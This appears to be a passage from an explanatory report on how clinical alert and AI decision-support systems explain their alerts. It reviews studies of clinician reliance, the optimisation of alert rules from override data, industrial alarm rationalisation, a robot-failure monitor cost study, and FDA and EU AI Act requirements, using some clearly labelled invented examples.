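| Alert with a fluent, reassuring reason | 34 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 70 | 58 |
| Alert with readings the doctor can check | 36 of 40 | 4 of 60 | 40 | 92 |

The right responses are the correct alerts that doctors accepted plus the false ones they rejected. A hospital that looked only at acceptance would choose the reassuring reason, which produced the most wrong responses, and would conclude that the readings were worse than no explanation at all. (The last column counts a missed emergency and an unnecessary test as equally bad. A real hospital would weight them differently.)

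If explanations persuaded doctors to accept more alerts from some existing systems, most of the additional alerts they accepted would be wrong. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of a widely used commercial sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, in which only 12% of the model's positive results were correct. If doctors treated every patient the model flagged, about seven in eight of those patients would be treated for a condition they didn't have. The model also found only 33% of sepsis cases, and explanations can't help doctors catch the rest because those cases trigger no alert.

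### Two explanations for the same alert

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024, for 45 to 60 minutes each. None of them used an AI-driven decision tool at work, and three still charted observations on paper. The researchers showed them a prototype from the Brisbane deterioration project that listed the three main factors identified by each of two explanation methods.

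The prediction was correct for both patients in the exercise. For the first, the patient already described, only one method identified the vital sign that set off the alarm. For the second, both methods identified the vital sign responsible but ranked it differently. This kind of disagreement, which worries data scientists, didn't bother these clinicians much.

Their reasons make sense for an alert that means "go and look at this patient", because a nurse at the bedside will probably check both oxygen and heart rate, whichever one the message mentions. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and that they would weigh it against everything else they knew. Three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six put more trust in accurate predictions than in accurate explanations, including a senior nurse who said they would take an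 alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great".

This tolerance is riskier when the alert may be false. Rahman and colleagues chose correct predictions to test whether an imperfect explanation would lead clinicians to disregard a good alert. On a ward, nobody knows yet whether the alert is correct, and the stated reason is one of the few things a clinician can use to judge it.

The participants also tended to judge an explanation by how well it matched their own view of the patient, and twelve said this agreement built trust. By that test, a doctor would accept a false reason, like the invented "oxygen falling" message for a patient who was well, if it fitted what they already suspected. One senior doctor said "method two" made more sense because it fitted "my ground truth". The quotation doesn't show which patient the doctor was discussing, but for the first patient, method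 two was the one that missed the vital sign.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that conflicting explanations can be useful because they encourage clinicians to question what they see. But clinicians need to see both explanations to benefit, and a working tool would normally show only one list of factors. A nurse who got the wrong list would have nothing to compare it with. A wrong factor also matters more when it affects treatment, since low oxygen and low blood pressure require different first steps.

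Fourteen interviews can show how clinicians reason, but not how common each view is. The counts only include people who raised a point, so the eight who didn't mention trusting predictions over explanations may well have held that view too. The researchers recruited through colleagues and those colleagues' contacts, which may have brought in people with an interest in such tools. They asked about a prototype on a desktop screen, and no participant had to act on a false alert or choose between two patients.

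### What changes a prescription?

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 86 intensive care doctors that measured what doctors do rather than what they expect to do. Each doctor read 16 sepsis cases on a computer and prescribed intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for each patient.

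The cases came in four versions, and every doctor saw all four versions with different patients. One gave no advice. Another showed the doses that other doctors had prescribed. A third showed a dose suggested by an AI system, and the fourth added a simple explanation of which inputs had been most important to the suggestion. The table gives the average distance between the doctors' doses and the doses for the same patients without advice:

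| Advice | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (mcg per kg per minute) | Time per case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

The AI's suggestion clearly influenced the doctors, while the effect of seeing other doctors' doses could have been due to chance. Adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors took about as long with the explanation as they did without it or with no advice (83 seconds), so they probably didn't study it closely.

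Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average rating of 2.2, and senior doctors gave 2.0. The ratings were unrelated to how closely each doctor had followed the explained suggestions. A hospital that used a satisfaction survey to choose between explanations could therefore pick one that made no difference to treatment, or reject one that did.

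Nagendran and colleagues measured how much doctors' prescriptions shifted, but the experiment can't show whether the advice or the explanation improved any prescription, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients. An explanation could have helped by leading doctors to ignore a few bad suggestions, which would make the average shift smaller. The explanation was also very basic, and several doctors said the inputs it listed didn't seem physiologically plausible. A better explanation might have had more effect.

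The advice also changed how much prescriptions varied between doctors, with or without an explanation. They varied more when the suggested dose was higher than doctors would normally give, and less when it was lower. A hospital that introduces such advice to standardise treatment may make treatment less consistent for some patients.

In another experiment from 2023, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations to a model's output did not significantly change satisfaction, trust or understanding. Most participants already had a positive view of the output alone, which left less room for improvement. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports that a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust when they are clear and relevant, but can lower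 it when they are confusing.

### When the advice is wrong

Explanations should be most useful when the advice is wrong, since they give the clinician a chance to notice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). According to The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. They included doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

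*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* compares diagnoses made without AI to diagnoses made with predictions from either a standard model or a systematically biased one. Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% higher with the standard model and its explanations than without AI. Accuracy fell by 11.3% with the biased model, and explanations did not mitigate the harm.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted the biased model's use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. So an explanation can identify a real fault and still not help clinicians. The format may be partly to blame. The explanations were images and, like the heat map of the bridge shadow, could show where the model had found something but not what it had found. A sentence such as "this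 prediction relies on bone density" might have helped more, though the experiment didn't test one.

Wrong advice can also reduce clinicians' accuracy more than correct advice improves it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases alone and then again with AI support. Their accuracy rose by 3% when the advice was correct and fell by 7% when it was incorrect. At those rates, advice would stop improving overall accuracy once about 30% of it was wrong.

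Doctors reject dangerous advice much more often when the danger is obvious. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues built a simulated ward for *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six patients with sepsis. They chose their doses, then saw the recommendation of a fictional AI system with four kinds of explanation. The recommended dose was dangerously high or low for two of the patients.

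The doctors said that if the system were about to give the dose automatically, they would stop it for 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 83% rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, who would probably have avoided the mistake too. By contrast, Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

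Festor and colleagues used extreme doses and set no time limit, so the 83% is probably higher than it would be for subtle errors on a busy ward. Every doctor also saw the explanations, so the results cannot show whether the explanations helped.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, used eye-tracking glasses to analyse where 19 of the 38 doctors looked. These doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was dangerous and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation 94 times with dangerous advice and 75 times with safe advice. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

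Festor and colleagues also found that doctors didn't look at the chart or the monitor more after a dangerous recommendation than after a safe one. Most seem to have recognised the dangerous dose from what they already knew. They still rated the explanations as useful, at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at each explanation.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a more favourable result from an experiment that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Those who saw explanations did better overall at agreeing with the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones than those who saw none. This is the right thing to measure, but a combined score can also rise if clinicians accept more correct advice and get no better at spotting incorrect advice. The review also reports that over-reliance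 (following AI advice even when it is wrong) sometimes occurred when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) proposes that an explanation condenses the case into a few cues, and a clinician in a hurry may then look only for evidence that fits them. For example, a nurse who reads "possible sepsis: fever, fast heart rate" may check for infection and not consider a reaction to the blood transfusion that began an hour ago.

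The same paper cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to form their own judgement before seeing it. The doctors in the simulated ward chose a dose before seeing the AI's advice, which may be another reason they rejected so many dangerous recommendations. This method suits planned decisions, such as the next hour's fluids, but not an alert meant to draw attention to a patient nobody was thinking about.

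Doctors who stop trusting a monitor because it is often wrong are responding correctly. Designers sometimes want explanations to make up for this lost trust, and *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* suggests that good ones may partly do so. But hospitals shouldn't want an explanation that restores trust without making the monitor more accurate, because it would make doctors' decisions worse.

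### Alerts in working hospitals

Experiments with written cases can't show whether patients benefit. The best evidence on that comes from sepsis alerts, because early antibiotics can save lives and hospitals already record when they give them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a randomised trial at one centre in Thailand. In the trial, 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care.

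Giving antibiotics sooner is a good sign, but it doesn't show that more patients survived. The percentages also cover only patients who had sepsis, so they leave out anyone who received unnecessary antibiotics after a false alert.

In a larger study of TREWS, an early warning system for sepsis, 6,877 patients at five hospitals met the criteria for the condition. Azamfirei and colleagues report that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

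The comparison is between patients whose clinicians responded quickly and those whose clinicians didn't, and nobody assigned the response at random. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, notes that clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or when a patient is more clearly infected. Both could affect survival regardless of the alert. The review also cites an evaluation that found 17% lower mortality after a hospital introduced another sepsis model. The researchers adjusted for existing trends, but other improvements in care during the same period could still explain part of the difference.

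*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026) argues that the benefit of an alert depends heavily on who receives it and what they do next. An alert that only flags possible sepsis could save time if it goes to a nurse with authority to draw blood cultures, while a detailed alert could go unread in the inbox of a doctor who is in surgery.

None of these studies gave some clinicians an alert with its reasons and others the same alert without them. They therefore can't show how much the reasons contributed, even where an alert listed its main factors, or whether explained alerts save more patients than unexplained ones. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 studies of explanation methods in medicine and noted a lack of research on clinicians' trust or the tools' usability in real-world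 settings.

### What should the message contain?

Suppose that a model predicts at 14:00 that a ward patient will deteriorate. The hospital could send any of these messages:

- "High risk of deterioration. Main factors: breathing rate, oxygen level, length of stay."
- "High risk of deterioration. Breathing rate 26 per minute, up from 18 at 08:00 (ward limit 24). Oxygen 93%, down from 97%."
- "High risk of deterioration. Review the patient within 30 minutes."

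A list of factors is quick to read and easy to produce from attributions. Most of the cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* agreed that SHAP was excellent for a quick overview. But a list may include facts that the reader can't use. A senior nurse in Rahman and colleagues' study objected to length of stay as a factor, because staff already know that patients who stay longer have more complications.

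Ten of the 14 clinicians in that study wanted information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. The message with the readings gives them this information, which a nurse can compare with the bedside monitor. If the oxygen sensor has slipped off the patient's finger, she can see that the alert was based on a bad value. None of the experiments described here compared a plain list with a message that gives readings, limits and trends, so the support for this format comes from what clinicians say they want and the errors it would let them catch.

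The readings shown in an explanation also have to match what the model used. A learned model may have triggered the alert from the latest breathing rate alone, without using the rise since 08:00 or the ward's limit of 24. If the hospital adds the rise and the limit because nurses find them useful, the message should separate this background information from what the model used. Otherwise, a nurse could reasonably think that a breathing rate of 23 would not have triggered the alert.

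The system can also interpret the factors in clinical language. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians saw a result alone, a result with SHAP, and a version with a clinical explanation. They accepted the system's advice most with the clinical explanation, and acceptance correlated with their ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability. This is good evidence that wording matters, and a developer with an accurate model could use clinical explanations to get more correct alerts accepted. The study doesn't show that clinicians would reject wrong advice more often, and a fluent clinical explanation could also make wrong advice more convincing.

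Suggesting an action saves the most time when the right response is simple and harmless, such as measuring a vital sign again. Suggesting a treatment is more hazardous. Doctors in the dosing experiment changed their prescriptions after seeing a suggested dose with no explanation. One senior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that they would trust such a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or its dose. A deterioration alert can therefore suggest a review and leave the treatment to the reviewing doctor.

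A clinician's experience affects which message works best, though the evidence is mixed. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study expected junior staff to need explanations most, partly to help them learn. In the 2023 experiment on attitudes, less experienced professionals found the tool more helpful even without explanations. But years of experience made little difference to how closely doctors followed the AI in the dosing experiment.

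Junior doctors are also less likely to recognise a wrong explanation, so the message should make it easy for them to get help. In the simulated ward, doctors with less than five years of intensive care experience asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for their seniors. They stopped or escalated about the same share of dangerous recommendations as the seniors. A line such as "Registrar on call: 4417" could help a junior doctor at night more than three additional factors in the explanation.

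Seven participants in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted short, optional explanations. A cardiovascular clinician proposed showing the main factors immediately and letting users click to open a counterfactual explanation. This layout suits both a nurse with ten seconds and a doctor with time to investigate. However, it relies on people opening the details when the alert is wrong, and the doctors in the eye-tracking study paid little or no extra attention to the explanations when the advice was dangerous.

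The first line should therefore show the information most likely to reveal that an alert is false. In the invented potassium case, that is the time of the last result. If the doctor has to click to see that time, they may cancel the order or override the alert without noticing that the result predates the patient's dialysis.

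## How do designers use explanations to correct an alert system?

A doctor who notices that an alert used a potassium result from before the patient's dialysis can override that one alert. If the hospital keeps a record of why each alert fired, a designer may find that pre-dialysis results triggered 240 alerts in a year, and can then change the rule.

### From single alerts to a new rule

The following figures are invented. The hospital's potassium rule fired 1,000 times last year, and the designer works through five steps:

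1. Collect. For each alert, she stores the conditions and their values, other facts about the patient, what the doctor did, and the outcome. Here the outcome is the next blood test, which confirmed a potassium level above 5.5 mmol/L in 150 cases.
2. Group. She sorts the alerts by facts that they share, such as the ward or a recent dialysis session.
3. Compare. She looks for groups with many false or overridden alerts. One group has 240 alerts for patients who'd had dialysis since their last result. Another has 200 alerts with a result of 5.6 or 5.7, barely over the limit.
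4. Change. She drafts an exclusion for the dialysis patients and, separately, a higher limit.
5. Replay. She runs each draft on last year's traces and counts the alerts that disappear.

| Draft | False alerts removed | True alerts lost | False alerts removed per true alert lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert after dialysis | 234 | 6 | 39 |
| Limit raised from 5.5 to 5.7 | 160 | 40 | 4 |

The dialysis exclusion is a much better tradeoff, but she should still read the six records. If staff cut the dialysis short in all six cases, she can limit the exclusion to patients who completed a session, and the replay will then lose no true alerts.

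She couldn't have sorted a year of messages that read only "High risk." But the explanations alone wouldn't have been enough to find the dialysis patients, because dialysis isn't one of the rule's conditions. She found that group only because she had also stored facts that the rule never tests. A patient's record holds thousands of such facts, and nobody can try every grouping by hand.

### Three million alerts

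In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) automated the search for such groups. They analyzed 2,991,823 firings of 139 alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from 2019 and 2020. For each firing, they had 2,689 facts from before the alert appeared, including diagnoses, laboratory results and the clinician's department. Clinicians accepted the alert in 12.3% of firings.

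Hand-written rules had raised these alerts, so the reason each one fired was already known. The researchers instead trained models to predict whether the clinician would accept an alert, and explained those predictions. The best model, a set of decision trees built with the LightGBM software, had an AUROC of 0.919. But it identified only 44% of the accepted alerts, and its accuracy of 91% was little better than the 88% it would have reached by always predicting "not accepted".

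Three methods turned the models' patterns into if-then rules. Two searched for patterns across all the data, and the third, Anchors, explains single predictions. A rule might be "if the patient is in hospice care, the clinician is unlikely to accept a reminder about breast cancer screening". The matching suggestion is to stop showing the reminder for hospice patients.

Small groups can look bad by chance, so the researchers estimated how sure they could be of each group's acceptance rate. With *b* firings accepted and *a* not accepted, they modelled the rate as

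Beta(1 + *b*, 1 + *a*)

In one example, clinicians accept 16 of 1,000 reminders for hospice patients, and the formula gives a 78% probability that the true acceptance rate is 2% or less. A suggestion qualified only if this probability was above 50%, clinicians had rejected more than 98% of the firings it would remove, and it would remove no more than 40% of the alert's firings. Two experts set these and several other limits after reading 1,000 random suggestions.

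Liu and colleagues first compared the remaining 1,727 suggestions with the hospital's log of changes to its alerts, and 76 matched a change in full or in part. They then interviewed staff about the others, and the staff judged 20 more to be clinically correct. The 96 helpful suggestions concerned 18 alerts and would have prevented 278,807 firings, or 9.3% of the total.

One alert, a warning against NSAIDs in pregnancy, kept firing on the postpartum ward, where the patients had already given birth. Another, with advice on a first dose of the blood thinner warfarin, appeared at visits to a clinic where almost every patient was already taking the drug.

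Two administrative alerts account for 92% of the avoidable firings. One reminds staff to record that a patient has reached the assigned bed, and the other reminds them that they haven't yet made decisions about a new patient's home medicines. The suggestions would have removed only about 1% of the other 137 alerts' combined firings.

People had also found most of the improvements already. The hospital had made 62% of the helpful changes by 2021 and another 16% after 2022, but its reviewers had missed the remaining 22%. Liu and colleagues argue that a hospital with fewer reviewers would gain more. This is plausible but needs testing at other hospitals.

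A model can remove far more alerts if it decides case by case. An earlier filter from the same group suppressed 54.1% of medication alerts in a test and missed 0.9% of the alerts clinicians had accepted. But an expert can't read such a filter and object to part of it, as she can with a rule like "don't fire on the postpartum ward".

### A dismissed alert may still be right

The filter and the suggestions were based only on what clinicians had done, not on evidence about whether patients were in danger. One suggestion was to stop showing an alert about suicidal thoughts to staff from a psychiatric consultation department, who rarely accepted it. The experts rejected this because the department a clinician logs in from has no bearing on whether the patient is at risk. They thought the staff might need retraining. They also rejected a suggestion to silence a reminder to record children's weights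 at one hospital, because the low acceptance could point to a gap in training.

Reviews of patients' charts show that an overridden alert isn't always a false alarm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, in which reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The lowest figure comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, where doctors overrode 78% of alerts about drugs and kidney function. Reviewers examined 289 of those overrides and judged 85 appropriate. A designer who counted every override as a false alarm would have weakened an alert that doctors were mostly wrong to ignore.

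Designers can judge alerts by something other than whether doctors override them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* did this with 101,492 allergy alerts from one Alabama hospital in 2023. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them, so the overrides could hardly separate good alerts from bad. The researchers instead checked whether the patient had received the drug before. In 70% of alerts the patient had, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. The researchers conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts safely. The lower figure is safer because a dose given before the allergy was recorded may have caused the reaction. Both figures assume that patients who received the drug tolerated it.

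Clinicians' comments on alerts can also show designers what to correct. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that recommended insulin and repeatedly drew the comment "patient is already on insulin". Researchers found that the alert's rule overlooked some earlier doses. Vanderbilt's clinicians write about 86,000 comments a year, too many for reviewers to read, so the study used GPT-4 to summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated these summaries and ones by two physicians without knowing who had written each. GPT-4's were more complete (3.4 against 2.7 on a five-point scale) and about equally accurate.

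Some causes don't appear in any record of alerts. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, reviewed about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic and found that 11 of them produced nearly half of all overrides. One of the 11, about patients under the wrong infection precautions, began appearing much more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviews with users revealed that the clinic had ended universal masking at about that time.

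The Mayo panel also discussed a suicidal-thoughts alert that nurses overrode 98% of the time. The panel blamed the design, because the alert fired on any diagnosis of depression in the patient's history rather than on the reason for admission. Vanderbilt's experts had suspected a training problem with a similar alert. Neither hospital could have learned from override counts alone whether to change the alert's design or train its staff.

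The Vanderbilt and Alabama studies both used old records. Liu and colleagues want a trial that puts the suggestions into practice at several hospitals, because the effect on patients is still unknown.

### Alarm rationalisation

Refineries and chemical plants had too many alarms before hospitals did. Once engineers could create an alarm by typing a limit into a control system, they created thousands. Investigators named the excessive number of alarms as an important factor in the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales.

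In industry, designers correct alarm systems through alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews every existing or proposed alarm. According to Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, the team asks whether the alarm indicates an abnormal condition, whether the operator has to act, and whether another alarm already covers the same condition. For each alarm that passes, the International Society of Automation (ISA) has the team document the type, setpoint (threshold), cause, consequence and operator action. The team then assigns a priority.

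An entry for the potassium rule might read: "Cause: potassium ordered for a patient with a recent high result. Consequence: dangerous heart rhythm. Action: cancel the order or repeat the test. Time to respond: before the first dose." Most of this entry is the explanation a doctor would need, written before the alert ever fires.

The method catches alerts that people cannot act on, a fault for which override statistics give only indirect evidence. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, requires every alarm to have a defined response and to leave the operator time to carry it out. One of the Mayo Clinic's most overridden alerts would have failed this test on paper because it prompted nurses to complete blood transfusion records that they could not complete during that visit.

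Rationalisation takes a lot of work. A sample plan in ISA's *Alarm management questions that everyone asks* estimates that the team will add or remove about 2,250 alarms, half of the total, and change the priority or setpoint of about 3,700. It puts the cost at $150,000 to $200,000, excluding travel and employees' time. Plants therefore document some alarms more thoroughly than others. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, HSE expects the most paperwork for alarms that a plant relies on to prevent a major accident.

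A team in a meeting room can also misjudge how an alarm will behave, so IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) includes monitoring in the same cycle, with measures such as the number of critical alarms per operator hour.

### Why did no alert fire?

Designers can search fired alerts to find the ones a hospital should remove, but this search can't identify patients the monitor missed, because the monitor produces an explanation only when it fires an alert.

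Even a written rule can fail without anyone noticing. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine faults at various hospitals, including false alerts and missing ones. A common cause was that a rule's list of medication routes (the ways a drug enters the body) included routes that don't carry the drug to the whole body. Suppose a rule reminds doctors to give an antibiotic before surgery unless the patient is already on one. If its list includes eye drops, doctors get no reminder for a patient who is using antibiotic drops for an eye infection.

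To investigate a miss, the designer starts with a patient who came to harm and replays the trace. She then looks for a counterfactual in the opposite direction from usual, the smallest change that would have turned silence into an alert. Here are four invented cases, the first three with the potassium rule and the last with a learned sepsis model:

| What happened | Smallest change that would have raised an alert | Likely repair |
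|---|---|---|
| Potassium ordered at 05:00, result of 5.8 at 06:10 | The order comes after the result | Run the rule on new results too |
| Last result 5.8, but 26 hours old | A result less than 24 hours old | Ask for a new test |
| Last result 5.4 | A result above 5.5 | Consider a lower limit |
| Score 0.62, limit 0.80, with an average value in place of a missing lactate result | The patient's real lactate of 4.5 | Get laboratory results to the model sooner |

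Only the third case is about the threshold. In the fourth, the fault was a late laboratory result, but a designer who saw only the score might have lowered the threshold to 0.62 and caused far too many alerts on the ward. The counterfactual can also show a gap in what the model has learned. If the smallest change that would have triggered the alert is "patient aged 75 instead of 30", the model may underrate the danger to young patients, and it probably needs more of them in its training data.

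She then has to rerun the corrected rule on past cases where no alert fired, because a lower limit catches the missed patient but also creates new alerts. She can't do this if the hospital stores traces only for alerts that fired. The hospital also needs a way to find misses that nobody reported, such as reviewing every patient whose potassium later rose above 6.5, whether or not an alert had appeared.

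### Is the alarm worth acting on?

A monitor can detect danger well and give clear explanations even when acting on its alarms isn't worthwhile. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether good detection makes alarms worth acting on, using simulated robot arms, each controlled by a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The study doesn't examine explanations, but one of its monitors is as easy to explain as the potassium rule. It counts the checks since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre between consecutive checks, and raises an alarm when the count gets too high.

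The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation at regular points in 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed. They returned to saved moments 128,340 times and either let the robot continue or had it carry out a fixed recovery routine (pause, release the object, pull back). They used the records to calculate how much would be lost with a third response, stopping and starting again.

Their calculation gives the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping still pays:

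break-even rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d* × *s* ÷ *k*

Here *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* is the share of failures that the monitor catches, *s* is the saving from stopping a failed run early, and *k* is the loss from stopping a run that would have succeeded. In the first of the two main conditions, 13.7% of runs failed and the gripper monitor caught 88% of them, on average 87 steps before time ran out. Stopping that early saved the equivalent of 0.09 of a reset. Each false alarm lost the equivalent of 1.24 resets, because the robot had to begin the task again, so one false alarm cancelled the benefit of about 14 correct ones. The monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.3%. In the second condition, with a different robot model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.0%.

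The study did not show that any monitor cost less than never intervening in either main condition. Standard measures of detection and timing nonetheless favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have cost more than never intervening if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs.

These rates depend on how often the robots fail and how much a failure costs. In three of six tests with deliberately weakened robots, which failed more often, one type of monitor cost less than never intervening. In every failure, a simulated robot ran out of time, so the calculation doesn't include broken equipment or injuries. If an undetected failure could kill a patient, *s* would be far larger, and a hospital could reasonably accept many more false alarms.

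Designers can also change how the system responds to an alarm. Of 66 failures in the first condition, 14 were still recoverable at some point if the robot simply continued, and 34 if it could also use the recovery routine. When the same alarms triggered that routine instead of a reset, the penalty from using the alarms fell by a factor of between 3 and 13, but still no monitor clearly beat doing nothing. Similarly, a hospital with too many false potassium alerts could keep its rule and have the alert offer a repeat blood test instead of blocking the order.

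## What must regulators and affected people be told?

American and European laws deal with three separate duties, and a hospital can meet one while failing the other two. The duties are to keep a record from which an investigator can reconstruct an alert, to inform the professional who has to act on it, and to explain a decision to the person it affects.

### A cancelled prescription

The following case is invented. On 14 May a woman with severe back pain visits a clinic in an EU country. At 16:05 her doctor orders 20 tablets of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. A machine-learning monitor from an outside supplier gives the order a score of 0.83 for likely misuse. The score is above the limit of 0.70, so an alert appears. The doctor cancels the order, and the woman goes home without the drug.

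The score was high mainly because of an oxycodone prescription from another clinic nine days earlier. That prescription belonged to a different patient with the same name. Without it, the score would have been 0.41.

An investigator could have found the mistake in the stored inputs, the doctor could have found it by asking the woman about the other clinic, and the woman could have spotted it herself if someone had told her which records the monitor used.

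### What American clinicians must be able to check

American law doesn't require every maker of clinical software to explain its alerts, but software that does explain them can go largely unregulated. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets for developers. In outline, the software must not analyse medical images or signals (Criterion 1), must work with medical information (Criterion 2), and must support a health professional's decisions with recommendations (Criterion 3). It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software (Criterion 4).

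For Criterion 4, the FDA's 2022 guidance recommended that the software or its labelling include:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs, how to obtain them, and the data quality they need
- a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic or methods, the data behind it, and the results of clinical validation
- the relevant facts about the particular patient, and any missing, corrupted or unexpected values

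FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says the 2022 requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet". According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA kept its recommendations in 2026 but now emphasizes usability much more. Developers should prioritize the details that matter for the decision and avoid overloading the reader.

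Only the last item on the list concerns a particular alert. For the invented potassium alert, it would cover the order, the 5.8 result and the time of that result. The other items describe the whole system, so a doctor could read them all without learning why a particular alert appeared. Nothing on the list calls for the developer to test whether the stated reason is faithful.

Criterion 4 also depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so evidence that clinicians ignored a product's explanations would not in itself make that product a device.

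### Alerts that leave no time for a check

In 2022 the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as failing Criterion 3, because a clinician who must act within seconds can't independently review much. Lawyers disagree about how the 2026 revision changed this. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed the discussion of time-critical decisions, so that more software can escape regulation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA remains concerned about time-critical recommendations but now deals with them under both Criteria 3 and 4. The FDA also moved its reference to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily) to Criterion 4.

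The National Law Review found that the FDA had deleted most of the time-critical language from Criterion 3 but left at least one passage in place, perhaps by oversight. JD Supra's account is therefore mostly right about Criterion 3, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device. The CITI Program explains that time-sensitive software generally fails Criterion 4, because clinicians lack the time to review the basis of its advice.

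These accounts mostly concern the version of 6 January, which the FDA replaced with a revised version on 29 January, according to *FDA Clinical Decision Support CDS Guide* (Chen, 2026). The guide still describes the approach to time-critical software as "refined", which is some evidence that the FDA did not drop it. The statute hasn't changed and still requires a chance to review.

In one of the FDA's examples, a feature that predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours requires review before sale. FDA Law Blog points out that the guidance doesn't make clear how much further ahead a prediction has to look to avoid review. A ward monitor that predicts deterioration within eight hours is very likely a device. The potassium rule probably isn't, because the doctor can look up the result before she decides.

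This division is sensible because if a clinician has no time to catch the software's mistakes, someone should look for them before the software reaches the ward. But a nurse can't learn from a review before sale why a particular alert appeared, so an urgent alert can meet the FDA's requirements and still come with very little explanation.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and triaging emergency patients. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices. If an outside body has to assess a product covered by these laws, AI is high-risk when it is the product itself or one of its safety components.

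The Act does not cover the potassium rule. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act's duties to explain therefore do not apply to rule-based monitors, which are the easiest kind to explain.

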